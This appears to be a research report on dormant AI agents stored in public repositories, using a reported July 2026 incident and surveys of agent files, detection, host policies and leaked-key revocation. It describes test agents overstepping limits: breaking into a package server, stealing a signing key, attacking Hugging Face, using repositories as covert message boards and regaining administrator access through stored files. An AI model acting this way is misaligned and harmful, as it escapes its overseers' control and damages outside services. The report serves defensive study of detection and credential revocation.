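HiddenLayer saw little sign that the agents used their stored files as memory. The agents wrote at least three versions of the code for one way of logging in to Hugging Face's systems rather than reusing one. One agent guessed file names in sequence when it could have listed the directory. When four copies of the same kind of process were running on one machine, the agent stopped its own and started another instead of closing the extra ones.

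HiddenLayer concluded that the attacker was very capable but had limited memory. It offered several possible reasons, including short context windows, sandboxes that reset between runs and many copies of a model working in parallel. Later findings by Wijk and colleagues make parallel copies a likely part of the explanation. Roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack by the afternoon of 11 July, when the uploads to these repositories began. If three of them each wrote a login tool without checking what the others had done, the repository would contain three versions even if every agent remembered its own work.

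The repeated work is therefore only weak evidence that any one agent forgot what it had done, and better evidence that saving files in a shared place doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. The message board had the same problem. One agent set up a folder for incoming messages on 9 July and announced it, but nobody posted there. Another agent tried the same idea about five hours later, apparently without seeing the first attempt, and others copied it.

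A restarted agent may also repeat work it has already done if its scaffold stores its notes but leaves the model to look for them. OpenClaw's scaffold avoids this problem by loading the notes automatically.

### The key material that agents reused on 19 July

The episode most like a restart began inside OpenAI on 13 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Agents broke into the package server and stole its signing key.

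A signing key is more powerful than a password. The server gives each administrator a digital pass, signed with the key to prove it is genuine. Anyone who has the key can make new passes that the server will accept. Cancelling one forged pass does little good, because the holder of the key can make another in moments, so the server's owner has to replace the key.

The earlier agents left the stolen key, encrypted, in a part of the server that anyone inside the test environment could read. They also left the material for decrypting it and the code for making passes. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found the files, decrypted the key and made a new administrator pass, which the server accepted. According to OpenAI, that model was an internal one from the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but with different late-stage training.

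In this way the agents regained administrator access using only a few stored files, without keeping a program running on the server. Attackers who want to return to a computer often leave an implant, a hidden program that keeps a way in open. Defenders can look for an implant because it has to run or be set to start. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need one, since they could generate new credentials at any time. Their access spread from the server to much of the cloud environment where OpenAI runs its tests.

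The six conditions for a restart show how far this resembles the return of a dormant agent.

| Condition | What happened on 19 July |
|---|---|
| The files survive | The key material was still on the server, probably since 13 July |
| Something triggers a restart | OpenAI started another test run |
| A computer runs the scaffold | OpenAI supplied the sandbox |
| A key works | The agents needed no API key, because OpenAI ran the model itself |
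| The provider still serves the model | OpenAI was running a different internal model |
| The provider does not block the account | The agents had no customer account to block |

The agents themselves met only the first of these conditions, by leaving the files. OpenAI unintentionally met the rest by continuing its research. If the files were in a public repository, someone else would have to supply the trigger, the computer and the API key.

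No particular agent came back either. The new agents had their own task, and no published account suggests that they took over the identity or goals of the earlier ones. This would not count as a migration under Zhao and Zhao's definition, which requires the same identity and the same body. The new agents did inherit an ability and the code to use it, which was still bad for the owner of the server.

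The earlier argument for revoking every credential in a repository at once holds only for keys and passwords that somebody can list. A signing key can produce new credentials after the list is made. Replacing the signing key before 19 July would have made the stored files useless, but nobody at OpenAI knew yet that agents had stolen it.

### The delay before OpenAI recognised its agents

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the outage of 4 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had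 taken control of the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see its significance.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first but couldn't tell who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system and states that the model is unknown. The company thought it might be a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, so it didn't know which provider to contact, or whether there was one.

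A scaffold-only agent may be easier to trace because its configuration usually names the API it calls. The tools these agents left in public were separate from the scaffold that ran their model, and that scaffold was on OpenAI's own computers.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records were full of real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Anyone who asks a commercial model to explain a malicious agent's files may get a similar refusal.

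On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about the package server, and responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from the agents' account at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its own systems. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

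OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after they first broke in and four days after Hugging Face announced the attack publicly. OpenAI was running the models on its own computers and had records of what they did, but these tests lacked the production safeguards that it says would have flagged the activity. The stored files helped confirm the connection because both companies could recognise the credentials in them.

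### Removing the files and stopping the models

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The repositories were on OpenAI's internal package server, not Hugging Face. The responders also rebuilt the compromised systems, cut off most outside network access for the tests and eventually removed the package server from the test environment.

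Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the affected credentials during its own response. Wijk and colleagues found that some of the remaining agents noticed when their access stopped. One tested a token, got an error and posted a note on the board that the token was no longer valid, so other agents didn't need to try it.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of models behind most of the attack and had locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

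OpenAI could do all this because it had held the model weights throughout. No published account describes an agent copying them elsewhere. Even so, OpenAI needed nine days after identifying its agents to find the last running version. A scaffold-only agent on a commercial API would usually share its model with many other customers, so the provider could hardly shut down the model to stop one agent. It would have to cancel the agent's keys or close its account, and leave the host to deal with the files.

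### A public wiki and a package site

Agents from OpenAI had used other people's websites for storage before July. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* describes two cases. In one, agents allegedly used a public website, DseWiki, as a message board months before the attack on Hugging Face and made more than 15,000 edits to it. Unlike the notes on OpenAI's package server, these messages were on a site outside the company, where someone else decided whether to delete them.

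The other case involves RubyGems, the main public site for code packages in the Ruby programming language. Agents began uploading packages there on 5 May and added more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. In response, the maintainers blocked new accounts for four days. That same week, agents began leaving notes for one another on OpenAI's package server, but no source connects the two cases.

The packages exploited a related website that automatically builds documentation for new uploads. Instructions in the packages made that website download documents from UK government sites, such as information about council meetings. The agents then put the documents into new packages and uploaded those to RubyGems, which they used to store and collect results. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and told The Register that they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks".

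The agents collected documents that were already public. TechRadar's account doesn't mention any prompts, memory files or unfinished work in the packages. The packages show that agents can fill a public site with stored data in two days, but their contents wouldn't have been enough to restart an agent.

The agents also tried to steal other users' RubyGems API keys through a flaw that nobody else discovered until July. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, though it could not rule it out. A stolen key would have let an agent upload packages under another person's name, which might have helped it store its files. It would not have given the agent access to a model.

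## Surveys of public repositories: telling a dormant agent from ordinary projects

About a quarter of active, established software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub now contain files written for AI agents. Researchers have counted these files in several large surveys, but did not try to count dormant agents. A host looking for a dormant agent would have to distinguish it from many harmless repositories with the same kinds of files.

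### How common agent files are

The most common kind is the instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells a coding agent how to build and test a project and what to avoid. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for these two files in 22,854 popular repositories and found at least one in 26.3%. The median project with such a file had 818 words of instructions. The share was 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

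*AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched for ten kinds of configuration, including instruction files, settings and skills, and found almost the same share in a different sample. It used a language model to exclude tutorials, templates and the like. Of the projects, 2,820 had only shared files such as AGENTS.md, which several tools can read, so the configuration doesn't show which agent a project uses or prove that anyone uses one there.

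A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, which an agent loads when it seems relevant. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Nine months later, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from public repositories.

Three other studies used different samples. *Agent READMEs* (2025) counted instruction files for three coding tools. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched a research archive of over 180 million repositories from GitHub and other hosts. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents in automated workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs at set times or after events such as a proposed change.

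| Study | Date of data | Repositories searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent READMEs* | 2025 | 8,370 with at least 5 stars | Instruction files in 1,925 (23%) |
| Khosravani and Mockus | April 2026 | Over 180 million | Claude configuration files in 21,078 |
| Destefanis and colleagues | July 2026 | Those covered by GitHub's code search | Skill files in 282,200 |
| Ogenrwot and colleagues | October 2026 | 196,938 with at least 300 commits and recent activity | Agents in workflows, now or in the past, in 6,345 (3%) |
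| Zarzycki | October 2026 | 22,854 with at least 1,000 stars and recent activity | Instruction files in 6,006 (26%) |
| Baltes and colleagues | November 2026 | 40,901 established projects with at least 10 stars | Agent configuration in 10,944 (27%) |

Most of these surveys would miss a long-dormant agent. Baltes and colleagues required at least two contributors and a commit in the previous six months, and Zarzycki required a change within 90 days. Both would exclude an agent that worked alone and stopped a year ago. Destefanis and colleagues used GitHub's code search, which covers only recently active repositories. The surveys are therefore good evidence of how common harmless agent files are, but they provide almost none about the number of dormant agents.

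None of the surveys counts memory files separately either. Baltes and colleagues recorded folders such as ".claude/memory" but left them out of their totals, because the coding tools they studied don't load configuration from those folders.

### Memory, personality and scheduled work

Memory files are a standard feature of popular agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the files in an OpenClaw agent's folder, citing OpenClaw's documentation. They include MEMORY.md, which holds long-term memory; USER.md, which holds notes about the user; SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and limits; IDENTITY.md, which gives its name; and HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist for regular background check-ins.

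OpenClaw gained over 179,000 stars and 29,600 forks within weeks, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Each fork is a copy of the program's repository, not of anyone's agent. An agent's folder is stored on its owner's computer by default and becomes public only if somebody uploads it.

Periods with no model running are also normal. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes thirteen OpenClaw agents that researchers ran on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A scheduler started each agent at intervals, and OpenClaw kept the agent's session between runs. During those gaps, the agents were dormant in the sense used here, though only briefly and under the researchers' control.

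OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a memory feature that is off by default. If the user turns it on, the agent keeps a short index of lasting facts in MEMORY.md and longer notes in dated logs. The next session loads at most about 6,000 characters of the index. The documentation suggests that a team can commit the memory folder to its repository to share what the agent has learned, so a public project may contain an agent's memory because its developers followed that suggestion.

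OpenHands instructs its agents never to record passwords or keys in these files. It also labels the loaded memory as untrusted, since anyone who can edit the repository could have added instructions to it. If an agent follows both rules, its notes are less useful to a thief and somewhat safer for a later model to read.

Some developers give an agent its own repository. *Verne and the Identity-Repo Pattern*, a developer's blog post, describes one for an agent called Funes. It contains a personality file, a running log, a summary that the agent reads at the start of each session, and detailed notes on past projects. The developer can run Funes on OpenClaw, Claude Code or Google's Jules, and regards the repository rather than the model as the agent. The repository is very close to a scaffold-only agent, though the post doesn't list credentials among its contents. Funes's known work includes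 maintaining a blog.

Scheduled workflows deserve more attention from a host than notes do, because they can supply a trigger and a computer, two of the six conditions for a restart. But they too are usually for ordinary work. Ogenrwot and colleagues classified the apparent task of 9,265 current agent workflows, and the largest groups were reviewing code (38.4%) and sorting incoming reports (34.4%). Even detailed records of an agent's past work are common in public. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects 635,886 agent sessions on GitHub's own platform, from 40,565 popular repositories, including prompts, intermediate reasoning and tool calls.

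### What a code host could examine

A scaffold-only repository has no weights to scan, so a host would have to check its file text, commit timing, account history and links to other repositories.

A search for text about survival would probably flag many ordinary OpenClaw agents. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) includes the personality file of a harmless research agent, which tells it that its files are its memory and adds, "They're how you persist." The researchers took the file's style from OpenClaw. The search could also miss a dangerous agent, because its notes might contain no such phrases.

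Technical traces can also be misleading. A workflow may name a variable for an Anthropic API key because it runs an agent, or because it tests an ordinary program that calls Claude. Ogenrwot and colleagues checked 96 records that had only weak evidence, such as a key's name or a provider's address, and confirmed an agent in 41 of them (42.7%). Stronger evidence, such as a step that calls an official agent tool, was correct 96.1% of the time, but it showed only that the workflow was set up to run an agent, not that the agent had run or done any harm.

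Commit timing is better evidence that a project is automated than that it is unsupervised. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds apart. No person types that fast, yet the agent had a user and was building a security tool for them. Likewise, an agent that commits code every few seconds may still have a user.

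A dormant agent has no current pattern of activity to examine, only the date it was last active, and long inactivity is very common in public repositories. When Ogenrwot and colleagues selected repositories with at least 300 commits, they excluded 143,943 (42% of the total) with no commits in the previous year. Most were presumably projects that people had finished or abandoned.

The account's history may not reveal an agent, because many agents commit under the name of the person who runs them. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025, and a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. The repository's age doesn't help much either, because new projects are more likely to use agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues found agent workflows in 7.9% of repositories less than a year old and 2.6% of older ones. A rule that treated new repositories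 with agents as suspicious would mostly flag people starting new projects.

Links between repositories can show that they belong together. Outside researchers used similar account names to connect some of the dead drops from the July attack, but they already knew about the attack. Without a known case to start from, it is hard to rule out the many innocent explanations for shared files and simultaneous changes. Just over half of the skill files in *GitSkills* are exact copies of another file, since developers share skills by copying folders. In the workflow data, 33 repositories belonging to the software company Pulumi removed their Copilot setup files together, and 32 repositories for packages in the R programming language removed their agent workflows on a single day. An automated detector could misclassify such routine maintenance as one operator controlling dozens of agents.

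A repository often doesn't show whether anyone supervises its agent. The owner may read every result in a chat app and leave no trace in the commits, and an agent that commits under a person's name may have nobody watching it. A supervised agent can also do harm, as when a criminal directed Gemini CLI in his attack on a dental clinic.

### Ten dangerous agents among 100,000

Suppose that a host has 100,000 agent repositories and 10 of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The expected numbers are

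10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct alarms,

99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9 false alarms.

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms, and about 10 of them are right. The chance that any one alarm is correct is therefore

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1%. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each repository, the alarms take about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, for ten real cases.

Reading the flagged repositories may still be worthwhile, because the analyst reads 1,010 repositories instead of 100,000 and will probably find nearly all the dangerous agents. But the host can't sensibly delete every flagged repository automatically, because about 99 out of 100 deletions would be mistakes.

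The result depends heavily on how many dangerous agents there are, which nobody has measured. If there were 100 instead of 10, about 9% of alarms would be correct. The result also depends on the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct with only 10 dangerous agents, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,000 harmless repositories.

A second check with the same error rates would reduce the 1,010 alarms to about 20, half of them correct, if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two classifiers that read the same notes would probably misclassify the same repositories, so the second check should use other evidence, such as whether the repository contains a working key or whether the owner answers a message.

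The 99% figure would also be hard to establish, because researchers have so few confirmed cases to test a detector on. Even if a detector caught all ten cases in a test, its true detection rate could be well below 99%. A detector that catches only 74% of dangerous agents would catch ten out of ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### What the hosts prohibit and remove

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit fake accounts, excessive automated bulk activity, attempts to gain unauthorised access to other systems, and use of the site to support attacks. They do not prohibit agents or stored agent memory as such. The mere presence of an agent that keeps notes on broken links would not break these rules. A repository that relayed commands to hacked machines, as the July dead drops did, clearly would.

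GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* also allows for research. It permits code that has both harmful and legitimate uses, and GitHub says it assumes good intentions. If attackers are using such a repository in a widespread campaign, GitHub usually restricts it to logged-in users and removes it only as a last resort. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans AI projects meant to produce child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project by considering its configuration, documentation, marketing and outside links together. This approach is sensible for agents too, but it requires a person's time.

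Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary. ConductAtlas warns that the hub's rules against platform abuse could catch people who run ordinary automated scripts or upload a lot of data, since the rules set no threshold for "excessive" data. Users report a repository through a form that opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This is a poor way to report a dormant agent with a working key, because the discussion could draw strangers to the key before anyone cancels it.

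The most detailed figures on removals concern copyright. In 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 copyright notices that affected 47,228 repositories, or about 18 per notice (TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*). Two months accounted for nearly half of the repositories, which TorrentFreak attributes to what were likely a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks. GitHub can evidently remove thousands of related repositories when somebody identifies them in a complaint.

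These numbers don't measure how often GitHub removes malicious agents. An older version of GitHub's *Transparency Center*, whose copyright totals match those for 2024, also lists 8,829 hidden accounts and 30,371 disabled projects under "Appeals and reinstatements". It has no separate total for malware or AI agents, and the summary doesn't show how many of those projects GitHub later restored.

### Copies in forks, mirrors and archives

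Removing a repository doesn't remove copies that other people have made. A fork is a copy under another account on the same host, and a mirror is a copy kept up to date somewhere else. When attackers misuse code that also has legitimate uses, GitHub keeps its restrictions temporary where feasible and doesn't aim to purge every copy from the site. GitHub's code search includes a fork only if it has more stars than the original, so someone who searches for copies of a dormant agent could miss most of them.

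Suppose that an agent's files exist in 30 places and that each removal request succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of removing every copy is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

Cancelling the agent's API key, by contrast, disables that key in all 30 copies at once.

Archives add copies of agent files that the original owner may not know about. GitHub's rules allow archivists to use public information. Among the surveys, Baltes and colleagues have archived the configuration files they collected, and Destefanis and colleagues have published the full text of nearly 1.9 million distinct skill files, with a mirror on Hugging Face. These copies help researchers study how agents change, but a skill that its author deletes from GitHub will still be in the dataset.

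People also copy things they expect to be removed. In 2025 the AI model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Those files were model weights, which are far larger than an agent's notes, so a popular agent would be much easier to save in the same way.

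### The cost of a mistaken removal

If a host deleted all 1,010 flagged repositories in the example, about 1,000 harmless projects would disappear. Some owners would have complete copies and need only an afternoon to restore them. Others might lose discussions and bug reports stored only on the site, and any software that downloads code from the deleted repositories could stop working. The deletion could also erase months of notes for a developer whose agent is stored in its own repository.

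GitHub acknowledges in its *Appeal and Reinstatement* policy that it sometimes makes mistakes. An owner can dispute a repository's removal, or delete the offending content and ask for the repository back. In a well-known case, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in 2020 after a complaint from the music industry and later restored it. That project had many users who would notice its absence, but the owner of a small agent project might not see the notice for weeks, and would then have to convince a reviewer that notes about waking up and continuing unfinished work are harmless.

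A host can avoid much of this damage by starting with steps that are easy to undo. It could pause a scheduled workflow, write to the owner and ask the provider to cancel an exposed key, without deleting any files. If the alarm was false, the owner has to turn the workflow back on and create a new key.

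## Measurements of leaked keys: how they are found and how fast they are revoked

When a key appears in a public repository, the company that issued it can cancel it without touching the files. For some model keys this happens automatically, and GitHub has said it takes a few seconds. Other leaked credentials have kept working for more than three years. How long a leaked key keeps working depends mainly on which company issued it, where the owner published it and whether anybody other than the owner acts.

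### From a commit to a cancelled key

Suppose the developer of the link-checking agent uploads its folder to a public GitHub repository, and one configuration file contains a Claude API key. GitHub scans the commit's text when it arrives. According to GitHub's 2022 documentation, *About secret scanning*, the scan covers the repository's whole history on every branch, so it can also find a key that the developer deleted in a later version.

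The scanner compares the text with known key formats, as SentinelLABS did in its malware hunt. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular providers' secrets, and also broader patterns such as those for private keys and database addresses. A match with a provider's pattern is more useful here because it identifies the company that can cancel the key.

The scanner may then check whether the key still works by trying to authenticate with it. Hugging Face warns that a network error can make a working key fail this check, so a failure doesn't prove that the key is harmless.

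GitHub next sends the key to its issuer. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, the message contains the key, its type and the address of the public commit, and GitHub signs it so that the issuer can confirm it came from GitHub.

The issuer decides whether to revoke a leaked key that GitHub reports to it. In August 2024, GitHub (2024) announced that Anthropic would revoke the keys GitHub forwards and notify their owners. Volcengine, a cloud computing company that joined the programme in March 2024, emails the owner but leaves the key unchanged (GitHub, 2024).

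GitHub can also stop some keys before they are published. Its push protection check blocks an upload if it recognises a secret in the commit. The developer can override the block, but GitHub then records an alert. Push protection covers only recent key formats that GitHub can identify with confidence, because older formats cause more false alarms. A scan after publication can catch more keys, but strangers may already have copied them, so somebody has to revoke them.

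GitLab, another code host, follows a similar sequence. GitLab's *Automatic response* describes a scanning job that reports the secrets it finds. GitLab then checks with a separate service which of these can be revoked, and that service sends each one to its issuer.

### What each company does with an exposed model key

OpenAI has the broadest stated policy of the three model providers. It immediately disables keys that it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. According to *API Key Best Practices*, Anthropic automatically deactivates keys that GitHub reports from public repositories, then emails the owner. Google blocks leaked keys from accessing the Gemini API by default. Callers then receive an error, shown in Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, that the key was reported as leaked.

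Hugging Face emails the owner when its scanner finds a working key, but users can turn these emails off. Its documentation does not describe any automatic revocation. However, Hugging Face lets anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face access token invalidate it. A stranger who came across a dormant agent could use this to cut off its access to the hub without waiting for the owner to reply.

| Company | Response to an exposed model key | Automatic cancellation? |
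|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Blocks some keys before publication and forwards keys from public repositories to participating issuers | No, the issuer decides |
| Hugging Face | Emails the owner if the key works, and lets anyone invalidate a leaked Hugging Face token | None described |
| OpenAI | Disables a key that it detects on the public internet or in an app | Yes |
| Anthropic | Deactivates a key that GitHub reports and emails the owner | Yes, for public GitHub repositories |
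| Google | Blocks a leaked key from the Gemini API | Yes, by default |

Whether a leaked key is revoked can depend as much on the host as on the issuer. If the link-checking agent's folder is on GitHub, Anthropic receives the Claude key and cancels it. If the same folder is on Hugging Face, the owner gets an email, and neither company's documentation describes a message to Anthropic, though Anthropic might still learn of the key in some other way.

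There is little evidence on how fast keys are revoked. When OpenAI joined GitHub's programme in 2021, GitHub (2021) wrote that finding a key, forwarding it, disabling it and notifying the owner took "just a few seconds" in total. GitHub was describing its own new service, and the figure is not based on a sample of keys. OpenAI's "immediately" means immediately after it detects the key, which could be long after the key was published. Google calls its enforcement "fast-acting" but gives no number.

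Coverage also varies by provider. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists push protection for OpenAI keys, Anthropic keys and Hugging Face user tokens, but only alerts after a push for ordinary Google API keys and keys from OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models. The table covers an older version of GitHub that customers run on their own servers, and GitHub has updated its patterns since then, so the gaps may be smaller now.

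### How many AI keys leak

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets and scans public GitHub commits. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, of which 1,275,105 were for AI services. The AI figure rose 81% in a year.

Only some of those 1.3 million secrets could restart an agent, because GitGuardian's category of AI services also includes search tools, systems for tracking experiments and programs that connect models to data. Leaks of secrets for these services grew about five times as fast as leaks of secrets for the main model providers.

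The total is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the same report. GitGuardian ties 55.4% of all secrets to a specific service and puts AI's share of those at 3.4%, which gives

28,650,000 × 0.554 × 0.034 ≈ 540,000.

The larger number may include secrets that GitGuardian's software classified as AI-related based on their context, but GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. By either count, hundreds of thousands of AI-related secrets entered public code in one year.

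GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, and presents them as an example of protection lagging behind new providers. Across the 1.94 billion public commits of 2025, that is about 58 keys per million commits. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* gives 7.12 per million for Claude keys, and its *Hugging Face user access token* gives 114 for Hugging Face tokens. Push protection may partly explain the low rate for Claude, but the number of people who use each service must also affect the rates. GitGuardian doesn't state which period the Claude and Hugging Face rates cover.

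GitGuardian also searched some places likely to hold an agent's own keys. In early 2026, within days of OpenClaw (then called Moltbot) becoming popular, it detected more than 180 secrets in public workspaces for the program. One gave access to a healthcare company's internal documents. A dormant OpenClaw agent would be stored in the same kind of folder, so working credentials do end up in public next to agents' notes. GitGuardian doesn't state how many of the secrets were model keys.

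A larger search covered configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked. Some leaks happen because users follow the tools' setup guides, some of which show the key written directly in the file. Many of the working secrets were for search services and databases. They would restore a restarted agent's access to these tools, but the agent would still need a model.

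Coding agents also contribute to the leaks. Across 2025, 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, but the gap had closed by December. GitGuardian links the improvement to a newer Claude model or to changes in how people used the tool, and points out that a human still decides what to publish.

These leaks are so common that finding a key in a repository is only limited evidence of a dangerous agent. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. In the earlier example of a host with 1,010 flagged repositories, about 1,000 of the alarms were false. If harmless agent repositories contain secrets at this average rate, a second check for secrets would leave about 56 false alarms. If all the dangerous agents had keys, about 15% of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 1%. Most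 of the repositories still flagged would belong to developers who had carelessly leaked a secret.

Truffle Security, which makes the scanner that Hugging Face uses, searched data for training AI models. Its report, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets*, lists 349 working GitHub access tokens, 223 of which gave full write access to repositories. A token with write access could let a restarted agent update its own files.

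GitGuardian and Truffle Security both have a commercial interest in showing that leaks are common. Neither company's results can confirm the other's, because GitGuardian counted secrets in new commits and Truffle Security counted working tokens in stored text. The results support the conclusion that working credentials are easy to find in public, but they don't give a precise estimate for model keys.

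### Secrets from 2022 that still work

To learn how long leaked credentials last, GitGuardian retested a group that it had confirmed as working in 2022. According to GitGuardian, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Over that last year, the share of survivors that kept working was therefore about

0.64 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.91.

If 9% of the remaining secrets continued to fail each year, half would stop working in a little over seven years. They failed somewhat faster at first, at about 13% a year until January 2025 if GitGuardian confirmed them in mid-2022 on average. This fits the earlier suspicion that keys don't fail at a steady rate, but the published percentages are too rounded to confirm it.

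The 64% figure covers only the secrets leaked in 2022 that worked when GitGuardian first checked them, although one heading in its report applies it to all secrets leaked that year. In the MCP files, GitGuardian could confirm that only 8.8% of the secrets worked. If 64% of those still worked after the same length of time as the 2022 group, fewer than 6% of all the secrets found in those files would still be known to work.

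A second problem, which matters more for model keys, is that if an issuer cancels a key within seconds, GitGuardian may find that it no longer works and leave it out of the retested group. The retest therefore probably mainly measures secrets that nobody cancels automatically. It also combines many kinds of credential and gives no separate result for AI services.

So 64% is not a good value for the survival of a Claude key in a public GitHub repository, which is probably close to zero after a year. It may be too low for a key whose issuer only sends an email. The 30% assumed in the survival formula would be about right for a mixture in which issuers automatically cancelled two-thirds of keys and 90% of the others lasted the year:

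(1/3) × 0.9 = 0.3.

Nobody has published the actual mixture, but the calculation suggests that most agents able to restart after a year would have keys outside the automatic schemes, even if those schemes covered most keys.

GitGuardian says old secrets stay valid for so long because they are hard to replace. An organisation may have copied one credential into several repositories, build systems and software packages, and shared it with suppliers. Revoking it could break any system that uses it, and many teams therefore leave it active.

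Stolen data from developers' computers supports this explanation. Malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of machines, and GitGuardian analysed them. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The malware did not reach agents' memory folders, so GitGuardian thinks the true number of secrets per machine is higher.

Leaked credentials can keep working after the exposed files are taken offline. GitGuardian also examined servers that stored software packaged as Docker images and that companies had accidentally left open to the public. About 18% of these servers became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the exposed credentials still worked.

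The clearest comparison between warning owners and going to issuers comes from a project on website certificates, which sites use with a matching private key to prove their identity. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and found about 2,600 that matched certificates still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent over 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and the authorities revoked them all. Certificates differ from model keys, but most owners of both had the chance to act and didn't.

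### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

A key can also gain new powers after it is published. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in a website's public code. Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* explains that Google used the same type of key to identify projects publicly and to give private access to Gemini. If a developer switched on Gemini in a project that already had a public Maps key, anyone who found that key could use it to call Gemini.

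Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 exposed keys that had gained this access, including some of Google's own. The owners had followed Google's advice when they published the keys. A harmless key in a repository could thus become a working model key without any change to the repository's files. The survival formula can't represent this, because it assumes that keys only lose access.

Google has since changed its keys, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). On 7 May 2026 it began blocking unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time, and on 19 June it began rejecting all unrestricted keys for Gemini. It planned to reject every older "standard" key by September. New keys are a different type that works only with Gemini by default and that Google can block quickly after a leak.

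The rule on dormant keys affects dormant agents, because an agent that makes no calls leaves its key unused. Google can apply the rule without finding the repository or knowing that the key has leaked. The later changes disable old keys whether or not they are in use. Together, the rule and the later changes should prevent many agents that stopped before 2026 from restarting on Gemini unless somebody supplies a new key.

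### Decoy keys and the first thief

To measure how quickly thieves find leaked keys, researchers can publish a decoy key that gives access to nothing valuable and alerts them when someone tries to use it. They record when they publish the key, when someone first tries to use it and when the issuer revokes it.

According to one widely repeated result, attackers try exposed keys for Amazon's cloud after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest cases. NHIMG, a group that publishes on the security of machine credentials, credits these numbers to a report called *LLMjacking*. The average is plausible but hard to evaluate, because NHIMG doesn't say how many keys there were, where they appeared, or whether researchers planted them. It also concerns cloud keys rather than keys from a model developer.

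If model keys attract thieves at a similar speed, automatic cancellation within seconds would usually come before the first thief, but an owner who has to respond in person would usually be too late. NHIMG puts the average estimated time to deal with a leaked secret at 27 days, about 2,300 times as long as the average wait for the first thief.

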